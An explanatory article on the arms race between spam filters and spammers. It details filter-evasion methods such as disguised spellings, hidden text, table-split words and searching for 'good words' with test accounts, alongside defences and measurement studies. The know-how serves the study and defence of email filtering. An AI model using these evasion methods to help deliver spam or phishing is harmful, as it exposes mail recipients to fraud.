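# How Spammers, Phishers and Malware Authors Adapt to Filters and Detectors

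## How filters, scanners and blocklists work, and what an adaptation lag is

Spam is unwanted email sent in bulk. Phishing is the theft of passwords and account details through messages and web pages that imitate a trusted organisation, and malware is software that harms or hijacks the computer it runs on. Email providers, browser makers and antivirus companies run automated defences against all three. Spammers, phishers and malware authors watch what those defences stop and change their attacks to get through. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) includes this effort to get past defences in its definition of spam, as unwanted communication that the sender means to deliver "notwithstanding measures to prevent its delivery".

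Computer scientists call the defender's side of this problem adversarial learning. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a system that Facebook built to deal with it. According to Stein and colleagues, the people whose behaviour a search engine learns from do not mind the learning or even help it, whereas a phisher does not want anyone to learn the pattern. So a defence that works well when it is released may work badly later, and a good part of its value depends on how long that takes.

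### Four kinds of defence

SpamAssassin, a free and widely used spam filter, relies largely on hand-written rules, each of which tests the message. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, by Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, gives the example of a rule that looks for four misspellings of "Viagra". Each rule has a score, and the program adds up the scores of the rules that match. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, a message counts as spam if the total is at least a threshold, which is 5.0 by default.

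Cormack shows how SpamAssassin gave one deceptive message a score of 10.2. The message got 1.0 point because the sender line held no real name, 2.0 for a link to a .biz domain and 0.1 for a missing recipient line. Two blocklists added 4.1 and 3.0 because both listed the link's domain, a fake "Western Union" with two v's in place of the w. SpamAssassin's learned word filter put the chance of spam at about 52% and so added nothing. Without the blocklist hits, the total is 3.1, so the same text with a link to a new domain that neither list held yet would have reached the inbox.

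A learned word filter replaces the hand-written scores with numbers that a program calculates from examples. People label a collection of messages as spam or legitimate, and the program counts how often each word occurs in each pile. The simplest method, naive Bayes, then scores a new message with this sum:

log-odds of spam = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

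The first term is the prior: how common spam is before anyone looks at the words. Each word then adds its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more often the word turns up in spam than in legitimate mail. Words typical of spam push the sum up and words typical of ordinary mail pull it down. If the sum exceeds a chosen threshold, the filter blocks the message. (Cormack writes the same rule with each word's own log-odds of spam minus the prior log-odds. That difference is the log-likelihood ratio.)

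This example uses the message "free pills today" and invented numbers. It assumes equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, so the prior term is zero.

| Word | Share of spam with the word (invented) | Share of legitimate mail with the word (invented) | Ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 20% | 2% | 10 | +2.30 |
| pills | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | +3.00 |
| today | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0.00 |

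The sum is 5.30, which means odds of 200 to 1, or a 99.5% probability that the message is spam. Suppose the operator blocks only messages with at least a 99% probability of being spam, a log-odds threshold of 4.60. The filter blocks this message. Now suppose the spammer replaces "today" with "meeting", which occurs in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail (these figures are also invented). The new word contributes −2.30, so the sum drops to 3.00 and the probability to about 95%, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. Spammers did learn to add innocuous words of this kind.

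The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another, although they aren't. Cormack points out that "sildenafil", the generic name of Viagra, mostly appears in messages that also contain "Viagra", so the filter counts nearly the same evidence twice. The resulting probabilities can be far off even when the filter classifies the message correctly. Rare words are also a problem because a word with no legitimate occurrences would give an infinite ratio, so programmers usually add a small constant to both counts.

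Malware scanners have traditionally relied on signatures, fixed patterns that identify a known attack. The simplest kind is a file hash, a short string computed from the whole contents of a file. Stevens (2017) ran ClamAV, an open-source scanner, in debugging mode to see how it recognised a copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. The signature consisted of a hash, the file's size of 47,616 bytes, and a name. Such a signature hardly ever flags the wrong file, but ClamAV's manual page *File hash signatures* warns that it stops matching as soon as one byte of the file changes. Scanners therefore also use looser signatures. Cisco, whose Talos group maintains ClamAV's signatures, describes body-based ones, which match content inside the file and can still match if other parts change.

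A blocklist records where attacks come from, not what they contain. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) traces the idea to 1997, when the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began listing internet addresses that had sent them spam. Other network managers wanted to use the list, and the two men published it through the domain name system, which computers use to turn names into numerical addresses. When a machine at 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver mail, the receiving server reverses the number to 99.2.0.192, appends the list's domain name and looks up the result. Any answer (by convention 127.0.0.2) means the address is on the list. The server can then refuse the connection or add points to a spam score, as SpamAssassin does. List operators find addresses through complaints and through spam traps, which are mailboxes that no real person uses, so they should never receive legitimate mail.

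### Why no defence can be as strict as its owner would like

All four could stop more attacks if their owners accepted more false positives, meaning legitimate messages or files that the defence wrongly blocks. With email, a false positive can do far more harm than a missed spam message, which usually wastes a few seconds. The blocked message may be important, and the recipient may never find out that it existed. Cormack once wrote a filter rule against a flood of misdirected bounce messages. It worked very well, but it also blocked a foreign embassy's reply about a visa application.

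When email volume is high, even a low false positive rate misplaces many legitimate messages. In the mid-2000s, Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that spam made up as much as 80% of all email and that a service like Microsoft's Hotmail could receive more than a billion spam messages a day. At that proportion, a billion spam messages come with about 250 million legitimate ones, and a false positive rate of 0.1% would misplace 250,000 of the legitimate messages daily. Operators of learned filters therefore block a message only when the filter gives it a very high probability of being spam.

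SpamAssassin's developers give similar advice in their manual. They call their default threshold of 5.0 "quite aggressive", suggest 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider, and warn against automatically deleting marked mail because users will complain. The default was still 5 in the manual for version 4.0.2. Blocklists can also catch legitimate senders, because an innocent company can inherit an address that a spammer used or share one with a spammer.

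An attacker can exploit this caution. He only has to create enough doubt about whether his message is spam that the operator would rather let it pass, as "free pills meeting" did at 95%.

### Ways to get past a defence, and ways to learn that it is there

Evasion means changing an attack so that an existing detector misclassifies it. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data the detector learns from, so that it misjudges more of the messages it sees later, including ones he had nothing to do with. Only defences that take in new data can be poisoned, but most good defences do. Hotmail asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label messages for training, and Facebook used its members' spam reports. Stein and colleagues found attackers trying to manipulate those reports, so they limited how many each person could file and scored the reputation of the people filing them.

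Attackers evade filters either by altering the blocked method or by substituting a different one. Phishers on Facebook at first sent messages with predictable subject lines. When the company filtered these, they altered the messages by putting punctuation, formatting codes and images into the text. Stein and colleagues describe a case of substitution, in which attackers turned to their stock of stolen accounts when they could no longer promote their pages through fake ones. The researchers also observed that spam tends to flow to whichever channel has the least protection and the widest reach. Substitution makes a defence harder to measure than alteration does, because a filter on private messages can keep a perfect record after the spammers have left for wall posts.

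Before an attacker can do any of this on purpose, he has to learn that something is blocking him. Any source of that information is a feedback channel. According to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, spammers opened their own Hotmail accounts and repeatedly sent test messages to them until they understood how to beat the filter. Some kept watching those accounts during the bulk mailing and changed technique as they went. They needed no account to test against SpamAssassin, since anyone can install the program, and Cormack reports that spammers routinely did so to test their mail before sending it. Blocklists can provide even more information. Levine explains that an entry should include the reason for the listing, and that mail servers often return this text to the rejected sender as the error message.

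Defenders can close some of these channels. Facebook, for example, hid a suspected phisher's messages from everyone else, including his target, but still showed them to him so that he saw no change.

### The adaptation cycle and its four timestamps

Attack, detection, new defence and changed attack form a repeating sequence, the adaptation cycle. Four moments are enough to time one turn of it:

- t1: the defender deploys a defence.
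- t2: the attacker notices that it is blocking him.
- t3: the attacker releases a variant that gets past it.
- t4: the defender reliably detects the variant.

Attacker lag is the time from t1 to t3. It includes the time the attacker takes to notice the defender's response and the time he takes to build something new. A defender who hides his responses lengthens only the first. Defender lag is the time from t3 to t4. The exposure window is the period in which the variant reaches its targets undetected. It equals the defender lag if the attacker keeps sending throughout, and is shorter if he stops early, as a spammer running a short campaign may well do.

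Suppose a defender deploys a filter on day 0, the spammer notices on day 2, releases a variant on day 5, and the defender catches it on day 6. Attacker lag is five days and defender lag one. If the cycle keeps repeating at that pace, with each detection serving at once as the next defence, users are exposed for one day in six, or about 17% of the time. In general the exposed share is

defender lag / (attacker lag + defender lag)

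and it depends only on the ratio of the two. Halving the defender lag to half a day brings the share down to about 9%, and so does doubling the attacker lag to ten days. A slow defender can thus be fairly safe against a slower attacker, and a fast one can do badly.

In the mid-2000s, most blocklists updated about once an hour. Some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from a single address before the listing took effect, then switched to another address they had ready, so their attacker lag was close to zero. A blocklist could miss most of this mail even when it worked as its operators intended.

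### Facebook's model of the cycle

Stein and colleagues divide the same cycle into four phases and ask who benefits from the length of each.

| Phase | Begins when | Ends when | The defender wants it | Facebook's means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | the attack starts | the defender first detects it | shorter | user reports, searches for unusual activity |
| Detect | the defender first detects it | the response takes effect | shorter | faster building and loading of new models |
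| Defense | the response takes effect | the attacker notices | longer | responses that the attacker cannot see |
| Mutate | the attacker notices | the changed attack starts | longer | reliance on features that are costly to change |

Attack and Detect together make up the defender lag, and Defense and Mutate make up the attacker lag. Separating first detection from a working response is useful because detecting an attack doesn't stop it. Getting from detection to response used to be slow at Facebook. For a classifier to use a new property of a message, engineers had to write the code, review and test it, and push it to thousands of machines. The company then built a small programming language for such properties, so that engineers could load them into running servers without a restart.

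Some features are harder for attackers to change than others. A phisher can easily reword a message, but when Facebook began to judge messages by the internet addresses they came from, attackers had to route their traffic through botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and proxies around the world, which takes money or effort. Facebook's simple counts, such as how often members had posted a link in the past hour, updated within 10 to 15 milliseconds. Features that drew on all of a day's activity were harder for attackers to adapt to, but they arrived up to a day late. Such features can lengthen the Mutate phase, because attackers need more time to adapt, but they can also lengthen the Attack phase, because the defender responds later.

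Stein and colleagues would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, on an attack that affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Their argument depends on how attacks spread on a social network, where each stolen account helps to steal more. In the phishing attack that they plot hour by hour, volume began low and grew exponentially within a couple of hours, and Facebook detected it in hour 8. With such growth, the last hour of exposure does much more harm than the first, so the exposed share of time calculated above understates the harm from a slow response.

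### Which of the four moments an outsider can date

t1 is the easiest point to date if the defence is public. SpamAssassin's developers released 25 versions between 2002 and 2010, all on known dates, and anyone can still download the old rules. A webmail company, however, has no reason to announce when it changes its filter.

To estimate t3, researchers depend on collections of old attacks. Guerra and colleagues used an archive of more than two million messages that spam traps had gathered since 1998. A variant may have been released before the first copy in the archive, which would make t3 look later than it was. Attacker lag would then come out too long and defender lag too short. The date of the next public rule or signature can serve as a rough estimate of t4. It is rough because the main SpamAssassin releases that Guerra and colleagues compared came out between nine months and two and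 a half years apart.

Almost nobody outside the attacker's circle sees t2. Guerra and colleagues infer it from a decline in matches after each release. The rules new in a given release matched fewer and fewer messages after the release date, which suggests to them that spammers had noticed. This is a reasonable reading, though spammers also drop techniques for reasons unrelated to the filter.

People inside a large provider know t1 exactly and can watch the mail change daily. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that certain techniques worked well on a broad range of historical mail, but spammers adapted within a week of their deployment at Hotmail. That would put the attacker lag at under seven days. They do not name the techniques or say how many there were, so the figure is an informed observation by the people running the filter, and others could not repeat it as a measurement.

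## Disguised and added words against learned spam filters

A spammer can lower the spam score that a learned word filter gives his message, without changing what he sells, by disguising the words that count most against it or adding words that count in its favour. The disguised words no longer match those in the spam the filter was trained on.

The invented message "free pills today" scored 5.30 against a threshold of 4.60. Suppose the spammer writes "p1lls", with a digit one. If that string never occurred in the training mail and the filter ignores unknown words, the message loses the +3.00 for "pills". Its score falls to 2.30, a spam probability of about 91%, and it gets through.

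If he adds words instead, the number he needs depends on how innocent they are. "Meeting" was worth −2.30, so two words like it more than cancel "pills". Few words are that lopsided. One that occurs in 4% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail is worth ln(4/5), or −0.22, and it takes 14 of those to cancel "pills". But the spammer only has to close the gap between the score and the threshold:

words needed = (score − threshold) / average value of an added word, ignoring its minus sign

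Here that is 0.70 / 0.22, so four weak words are enough.

### Hiding the incriminating words

John Graham-Cumming wrote POPFile, a free mail filter based on naive Bayes, and read a lot of spam to improve it. In January 2003 he presented *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003), which describes eleven tricks he had found. Several of them hide words or links from the filter while the text still looks normal, or is at least readable, to the recipient.

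| What the spammer did | Example | POPFile's reply in January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Split a word with an HTML comment, which mail programs do not display | "milli", a comment, "onaire" | Removed the comment and rejoined the word |
| Spaced out the letters | M O R T G A G E | Merged the letters |
| Swapped in digits or accented letters | M0RTG4GE, mõnéy | None described, though Graham-Cumming said filters needed to undo the swaps |
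| Cut the text into table columns | "D", "ipl", "oma" in three columns | None described |
| Wrote a link's numerical address in an unusual notation | http://7763631671/ | Converted it to a standard form |
| Put the whole message in a script that writes it out on opening | an encoded block of JavaScript | Searched the script for encoded text, but had no good solution yet |

The table trick was the most elaborate. A spammer selling university diplomas put the first letter of each line in one column, the next three letters in a second column, and so on. On screen the columns lined up into sentences, but a program reading the HTML in order found only fragments like "ipl" and "niv". Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) adds another method, writing letters as HTML codes that the mail program turns back into letters.

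Most of POPFile's countermeasures are forms of normalisation, which means converting disguised text back to plain words before scoring it. Full normalisation requires the filter to work out what the reader will see, much as a web browser does, and this takes a lot of computation on a large mail server. In *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering*, Sharma and Lewis, writing for the email security company Proofpoint, reported that undoing the disguise gave the best accuracy but was too slow for tens of millions of messages a day. Adding every new spelling to the filter's vocabulary involved a delay, part of the defender lag, because the company could add a spelling only after spammers had used it.

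They chose to detect the disguise and treat it as a sign of spam. By concentrating on words that spammers often disguise, they reached a detection accuracy of about 96%, though this improved the company's overall filtering by only 0.2%. Graham-Cumming did something similar in POPFile, which at first performed poorly against spam. He fed the classifier "pseudo-words" that recorded features of a message, such as a disguised "Viagra". He reported accuracy above 99.8% with these pseudo-words and better parsing.

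A disguised word can be stronger evidence of spam than the original. Suppose "p1lls" comes to appear in 0.5% of spam and, after the usual small correction for rare words, 0.001% of legitimate mail. Its value is then ln(500), or +6.2, twice that of "pills". Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, remarked that some spammers had realised that trickery made their messages easier to spot, although about 80% of the spam he examined still used tricks.

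Other spammers looked for new ways to disguise words. POPFile removed HTML comments by January 2003, and the 2004 talk lists a new trick that split "Viagra" with a zero-width image. The two talks place this variant's appearance within a span of two years at most, but they do not show which filter prompted it, so this is a very loose bound on how long attackers took to respond.

### Filters that work on characters

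Changing a word's spelling easily fools a word filter because the filter treats each spelling as a separate word. Virus Bulletin's *Fighting spam with data compression models* (2006) explains that what a filter has learned about "viagra" does not carry over to "v1agra". The article acknowledges that the success of such disguises is hard to measure and takes their popularity as the best evidence that they worked.

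The article proposed data compression as an alternative to dividing messages into words. A compression program predicts each character from the ones before it, and a character it predicts well takes few bits to store. If the program's model gives a message x the probability f(x), the message takes −log₂ f(x) bits. The filter builds one model from spam and another from legitimate mail, then compares how well they compress a new message. If the message takes 900 bits under the spam model and 1,000 under the legitimate model, the filter classifies it as spam. The "1" in "v1agra" takes extra bits under both models, but the spam model still predicts the final "a" well from the "agr" before it.

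*TREC 2005 spam filter evaluation track* (Cormack, 2006) reports a trial of 53 filters from 17 organisations on 318,482 messages, and singles out the compression method as particularly worthwhile. *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models* (Bratko, Cormack and colleagues, 2006) compares two compression filters with six established ones. On the largest public collection, with thresholds set so that each filter lost one legitimate message in 1,000, the compression filters missed 1.2% and 1.8% of spam, while the others missed between 2.6% and 6.9%.

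The compression filters did not lead on every collection. At the same false positive rate, Bogofilter, a word-based filter, missed 3.9% of spam on a second collection, while the compression filters missed 5.1% and 9.7%. On a third, SpamAssassin missed 25% and the compression filters missed 39% and 49%.

Bratko and colleagues also tested disguise by replacing characters at random. With 20% of characters changed, the messages were practically illegible, yet the compression filters still performed respectably and held up much better than Bogofilter when given only the subject and text. Spammers choose their changes more carefully, but they also have to keep the message readable. Compression filters do little against added words, because innocent sentences still take fewer bits under the legitimate model and so pull the result towards "legitimate", as they do in naive Bayes.

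Google later applied the idea of working from characters to neural networks. A neural text classifier needs a vectorizer, a component that turns text into numbers. Common ones cut words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and a disguised word breaks into unfamiliar pieces. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, describe a replacement that works in three steps:

1. It takes up to 16 characters of each word and writes each character's standard Unicode number as 24 binary digits.
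2. A small neural network converts these digits into 256 numbers, which act as the word's coordinates.
3. In training, the network receives pairs of versions of the same word, most of them with random typing errors, and the training procedure moves the two versions' coordinates closer together.

As a result, "v1agra" should land near "viagra", and the spam classifier can treat them alike even if it was never trained on the disguised form. The researchers tested a classifier of news articles against three published attack programs, which repeatedly try small spelling changes to find ones that cause a wrong answer. The attacks still succeeded 44.8% of the time with RETVec, compared with 71.3% with SentencePiece, a widely used vectorizer.

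Google's *Improving text classification* (November 2023) announced that Gmail's spam filter used RETVec. The company reported a 38% better spam detection rate, 19.4% fewer false positives and 83% less use of its specialised processors. Bursztein and colleagues, who tested RETVec in a Google spam model, report that it raised the share of spam caught by about 0.51 percentage points at a fixed false positive rate of 0.80%, which was 38% of the spam the old model would have missed. These figures imply that the old model missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. Google's 38% probably has the same meaning, since a filter that already caught more than 73% of spam could not catch 38% more.

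Google measured all these figures on mail that outsiders cannot examine. It tested RETVec internally for a year but did not publish month-by-month results, which would have shown whether spammers found a way around it.

### Adding innocent words

Google's announcement also mentions "keyword stuffing", or filling a message with words meant to mislead the classifier. Graham-Cumming had found several versions of this in 2003. Some spammers wrote white text on a white background. One put a long news report about weapons inspections in Iraq inside a meaningless HTML tag, which mail programs do not display. An email can also contain both a plain-text and an HTML version of the same message. Another spammer put a passage about farm rents in the plain-text version and a mortgage offer in the HTML version, which is the one most people see.

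POPFile ignored invalid tags and compared the text colour with the background colour. By 2004 spammers were using malformed colour codes, which Internet Explorer converted into valid colours by its own rules. A filter that did not apply the same rules could not identify which text was invisible.

Graham-Cumming doubted that a few extra words would confuse a Bayesian filter. Wittel and Wu tested this with a short advertisement for spyware-removal software. They added between 10 and 400 words to it, making 1,000 variants for each number of added words. They then ran the variants through two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, which they had trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. In one series they drew the added words at random from a dictionary, and in the other they drew them from a list of common English words.

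With 100 common words added, SpamBayes accepted 943 of the 1,000 variants as legitimate and marked the other 57 "unsure". With 100 dictionary words, it accepted none but marked 978 "unsure". With 200 common words, it accepted every variant, even after the researchers trained it on the original advertisement. CRM114 let none through in either series, and common words raised its spam scores. Wittel and Wu suspected that it had detected word sequences that indicated spam. They used only one advertisement, so the result shows that two filters can differ completely, but not how vulnerable either is in general.

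Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), worked on a larger scale. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 from the following week. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which adjusts all the word weights together to separate the training messages as well as possible. For each kind of attack, they estimated how many words would get half of the blocked spam through.

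| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words | Maximum entropy: words | Test messages sent to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | does not work | does not work | none |
| Most frequent in ordinary English | 898 | 845 | none |
| Frequent in ordinary English, rare in spam | 112 | 149 | none |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

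Random words made messages look more like spam, because spammers had already put them in so much of their mail. The figures for attacks without testing against the filter are the best results from four collections of English, including Reuters news and old internet discussion posts, and a spammer without feedback would not know which collection to choose. The list of 112 words that beat naive Bayes came from Reuters articles, but a spammer using the same method and source needed 735 words to beat maximum entropy.

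To test words, the attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. He removes words from the accepted message step by step, then adds words from the blocked one, until a single change pushes it just over the threshold and it is blocked. He then adds one dictionary word at a time to this version, and any word that gets it accepted is a good one. To find the best good words, he also adds a word typical of spam and checks which ones still get the message accepted.

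Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam on past mail than naive Bayes, but it was much easier for a spammer with a test account to beat because it gave some words very large weights. Adding the word it most strongly associated with legitimate mail supplied 63% of the score change a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

Lowd and Meek counted test messages instead of days, so their results do not give an attacker lag. They note that a spammer can test many words at once. They consider 100,000 test messages a reasonable number to send to get 10 million spam messages through, but say 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts. Their filters were also unusually strict, with a false positive rate of 10%, partly because users had mislabelled some mail. The filters were easier to beat at 5%, so a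 spammer could probably beat a cautious operator's filter with fewer words than the table shows.

### Retraining the filter

Lowd and Meek considered searching messages for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can copy paragraphs that contain the words he needs. They also considered having the filter give random wrong answers, which he could average out by repeating his tests. The only remedy they found effective was frequent retraining, since a word that spammers overuse soon stops looking innocent. (Training on such mail has its own danger, because the added words can lead the filter to block legitimate messages.)

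In their experiment, the attacker drew from a list of 1,000 words found by testing and added up to 100 to each message until it got through. The naive Bayes filter let through 63% of the spam it had previously blocked when he used the first good words found, and 87% when he used the best. The maximum entropy filter let through more than 99% in both cases. The researchers then retrained both filters on 5,000 additional messages, in which the spam had been altered in the same way, and gave these messages extra weight. The retrained filters blocked almost as much spam under the same attacks as the original filters had blocked without them, and in most cases slightly more.

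This test favours the defender, because the attacker kept using his old lists after the retraining and the researchers chose the extra weight that gave the best results on their test data. A real spammer would look for new words. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find them.

### A filter that anticipates the spammer

Retraining waits for the attack. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tried to calculate the attack in advance by treating filtering as a game with two players. The filter moves first and learns naive Bayes weights from untampered mail. The spammer then looks for the cheapest changes that get his message through:

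minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total reduction in score ≥ score − threshold

The spammer changes a message only if the changes cost less than he gains from delivery. In the main experiment, each added word cost 1 and a delivered message was worth 20, so he could add about 20 words before the cost outweighed the gain. The filter gained 1 for each correct decision, lost 1 for each missed spam message, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each false positive.

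The filter now makes its second move. It can work out what the spammer would do to any message, so it replaces the ordinary probability that spam looks like message y with

P(y | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every original x that the spammer would send as y

For the message "free pills meeting", the sum includes the probability that the spammer started with "free pills" and added "meeting" because it was the easiest way past the filter, so the added word no longer helps the spammer.

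Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the lowest penalty for false positives, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before any tampering and all 481 after the spammer added words. The filter designed to anticipate the added words missed 93. False positives fell from two to none, since an unaltered borderline message is probably legitimate if spammers always disguise their mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

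These numbers depend on the assumptions that the spammer knows every weight in the filter but does not expect it to adjust to him, and that the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs and can count on him to play perfectly. Dalvi and colleagues admit that such complete knowledge is unlikely in practice, but think each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek call the assumptions unrealistic, and in *Adversarial Learning* they model a spammer who has to learn about the filter.

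The spammer's half of the assumption is easier to defend than the filter's, because a few thousand test messages revealed enough good words to beat both of Lowd and Meek's filters. A limit of 20 words makes little sense for a spammer who can hide an entire news report with almost no effort, and a filter built for the wrong changes could do much worse than miss 93 messages.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds, with the spammer studying the latest filter before each one. The anticipating filter beat ordinary naive Bayes in every round, but the game never reached a stable state. The filter learned to treat the words the spammer added in one round as signs of spam, so he dropped them in the next. Once they were rare in spam, the filter stopped counting them as signs of it, and he used them again.

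## What archived spam shows about spammers' response to filters

Researchers have counted how often each trick appears in archived spam before and after filters begin to detect it, to see whether real spammers drop and revive tricks as the simulated spammer did.

Microsoft researchers measured how often spam sent to Hotmail used particular techniques in 2003 and 2004. The share that used HTML codes in place of ordinary letters fell from 5% to 0%. This trick is easy to detect because legitimate senders rarely encode a plain "e", and spammers stopped using it shortly after Hotmail and other providers began to look for it. Over the same period, the share that split words with HTML comments or other tags rose from 7% to 15%. Spammers can split a word in many ways, and some are hard to detect. The researchers concluded that spammers drop techniques that don't work and make more use of those that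 do.

The counts are yearly, so they cannot show whether spammers responded within days or months. The products spammers sold also changed a lot in that time. In a 2004 conference talk, Geoff Hulten of Microsoft compared two sets of Hotmail spam from about a year apart, according to an attendee's notes published by Apache (2004), the foundation behind SpamAssassin. Spam for Viagra and similar products grew from 17% to 34% of the total, while graphic pornography fell from 13% to 7%. If pill sellers and pornographers preferred different tricks, this shift would have made some tricks more or less common even without any response to filters.

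Other figures from the talk are harder to explain by a change of products. The average message contained 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004, so spammers were putting more work into each one. They also started adding links to respectable websites, a trick that appeared in no spam in 2003 but in 10% of it in 2004. The note-taker saw this as an attack on SURBL, a blocklist of domains that spammers link to.

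### How quickly a trained filter goes out of date

Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman saw spammers adapt to some of Hotmail's techniques within a week. They also found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks old. Computer scientists call this loss of accuracy concept drift, because the things a detector must recognise change after its training. In the TREC trials, however, filters did about as well on new mail as on old. Both findings can be true, because spam can change constantly without becoming harder to filter if each filter trains on mail from the same period as the mail it sorts.

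Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, measured the drift on two people's mail. They trained a filter on one month of a person's messages, tested it on the most recent month, and repeated the test with older and older training months. Their error measure is equivalent to the chance that the filter gives a random spam message a lower spam score than a random legitimate one.

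For one mailbox, the error was 0.02% when the training mail came from the month just before the test. It rose to 0.2% with training mail about six months old and was 0.1% at seven months. For the other mailbox, the error rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% over ten months, an increase well within the margin of uncertainty. A tenfold increase would matter to a large provider, but even the worst of these filters ranked 99.8% of such pairs correctly.

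Experiments that mix old and new mail can easily go wrong because a filter may learn to tell new messages from old ones instead of spam from legitimate mail. When the researchers trained a filter on new spam and old legitimate mail, it wrongly blocked much of the new legitimate mail. It had learned to recognise recent messages from clues such as server names, software versions and the daylight saving time marker. Mixing old and new mail worked far better once the researchers removed these clues.

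Martins da Cruz and Cormack also found that the text of messages seemed to go out of date faster than the headers, the technical lines that record how a message was created and sent. They suggest that spammers keep changing their wording to get past filters but still send through the same kind of botnet. They conclude that a filter can sometimes remain acceptable without recent training mail. This is consistent with what Microsoft's researchers saw, since spammers tested their messages against Hotmail's filter but had little reason to test them against the filter on a single person's mailbox.

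### Extinction and co-existence

A longer monthly series can show whether a trick dies out or persists. In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb ran SpamAssassin's tests on archived spam and tracked how often each one matched. They sorted the tests by three trends:

- Extinction: the technique declines to zero or nearly zero during the study.
- Co-existence: spammers still use the technique at the end of the study, even though the filter detects it.
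- Complex: the curve combines different trends or fluctuates a great deal.

Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the exercise on 169,274 spam messages from July 2003 to August 2007.

| Trend | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 236 tests (48%) | 316 tests (51%) |
| Co-existence | 64 tests (13%) | 197 tests (31%) |
| Complex | 195 tests (39%) | 111 tests (18%) |

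(Irwin and Friedman say they applied 634 tests, but their counts add up to 624.)

Both studies put about half the tests under extinction, but this agreement is weak evidence. Pu and Webb did not publish the procedure by which they sorted the tests, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. They first set aside the tests with the largest month-to-month swings as complex. They then gave each remaining test points for every month:

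- 10 points if it matched more than 10% and up to 80% of messages
- 5 points if it matched some messages, but no more than 10%
- 1 point if it matched more than 80%
- minus 10 points if it matched none, or minus 1,000 if this was the last month

They divided each month's points by the square of its position, counting back from the end, so the last month had full weight, the one before it a quarter and the one before that a ninth. They classified a test as co-existence if its total was positive and as extinction otherwise.

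Under this procedure, a test that never matched a message counts as extinct, even though no spammer stopped using a technique. A technique can also count as co-existent if it first appeared in the last two months, when it is too new to have shown that it can survive filtering.

Pu and Webb also had a larger archive, with an average of 38,889 messages a month compared with 3,385 for Irwin and Friedman. In a sample of that smaller size, a trick used in one message in 5,000 would be absent from about half of all months by chance, and if it was absent from the last month, it would count as extinct. Their messages came from only two sources, a personal mail server and a system for about 3,000 school users, and the school spam had already got past a blocklist. The studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin, and only 383 of the 795 tests in the 3.1 series remained in the 3.2 series that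 Irwin and Friedman used.

Neither classification uses the date when SpamAssassin began to detect a technique, so an extinct technique may have disappeared in response to a rule, or it may already have been declining before the rule was written.

### Six filters and twelve years of spam

Guerra and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. They turned off all rules that consulted blocklists, because copies of the old lists were not always available. For each message, they called the release with the most matching rules the best filter.

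Release 3.2.0, which Guerra and colleagues date to January 2007, was the best filter for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Apart from the oldest release, which had no predecessor in the comparison, every release did best on spam from the year before it came out. The researchers infer that spammers start to abandon tactics as soon as a new release detects them.

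But a filter that is no longer the best may still catch most spam. Release 3.3.0 came out in 2009, after its developers had seen the spam of 2007 and 2008, so its rules had an advantage on spam from those years. Guerra and colleagues also sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases scored them high enough to count as spam.

| Group of messages | Share of the archive | Caught by the four releases of 2002–2005 | Caught by 3.2.0 (2007) | Caught by 3.3.0 (2009) |
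|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam, probably with undisguised words such as "Viagra" | 41% | 57–88% | 98% | 97% |
| Prevalent from about 2004 | 36% | 2–22% | 100% | 99% |
| Growing from 2007 | 12% | 1–20% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly from before 2002 | 11% | 2–17% | 33% | 0% |

Weighted by group size, these figures mean that release 3.2.0 caught about 80% of the archive. The kind of spam that became prevalent around 2004 still made up almost half of all spam in 2010, three years after 3.2.0 had begun to catch nearly all of it. Many senders had clearly not responded, and Guerra and colleagues think that some relied on old bulk-mail software while others still believed their methods worked.

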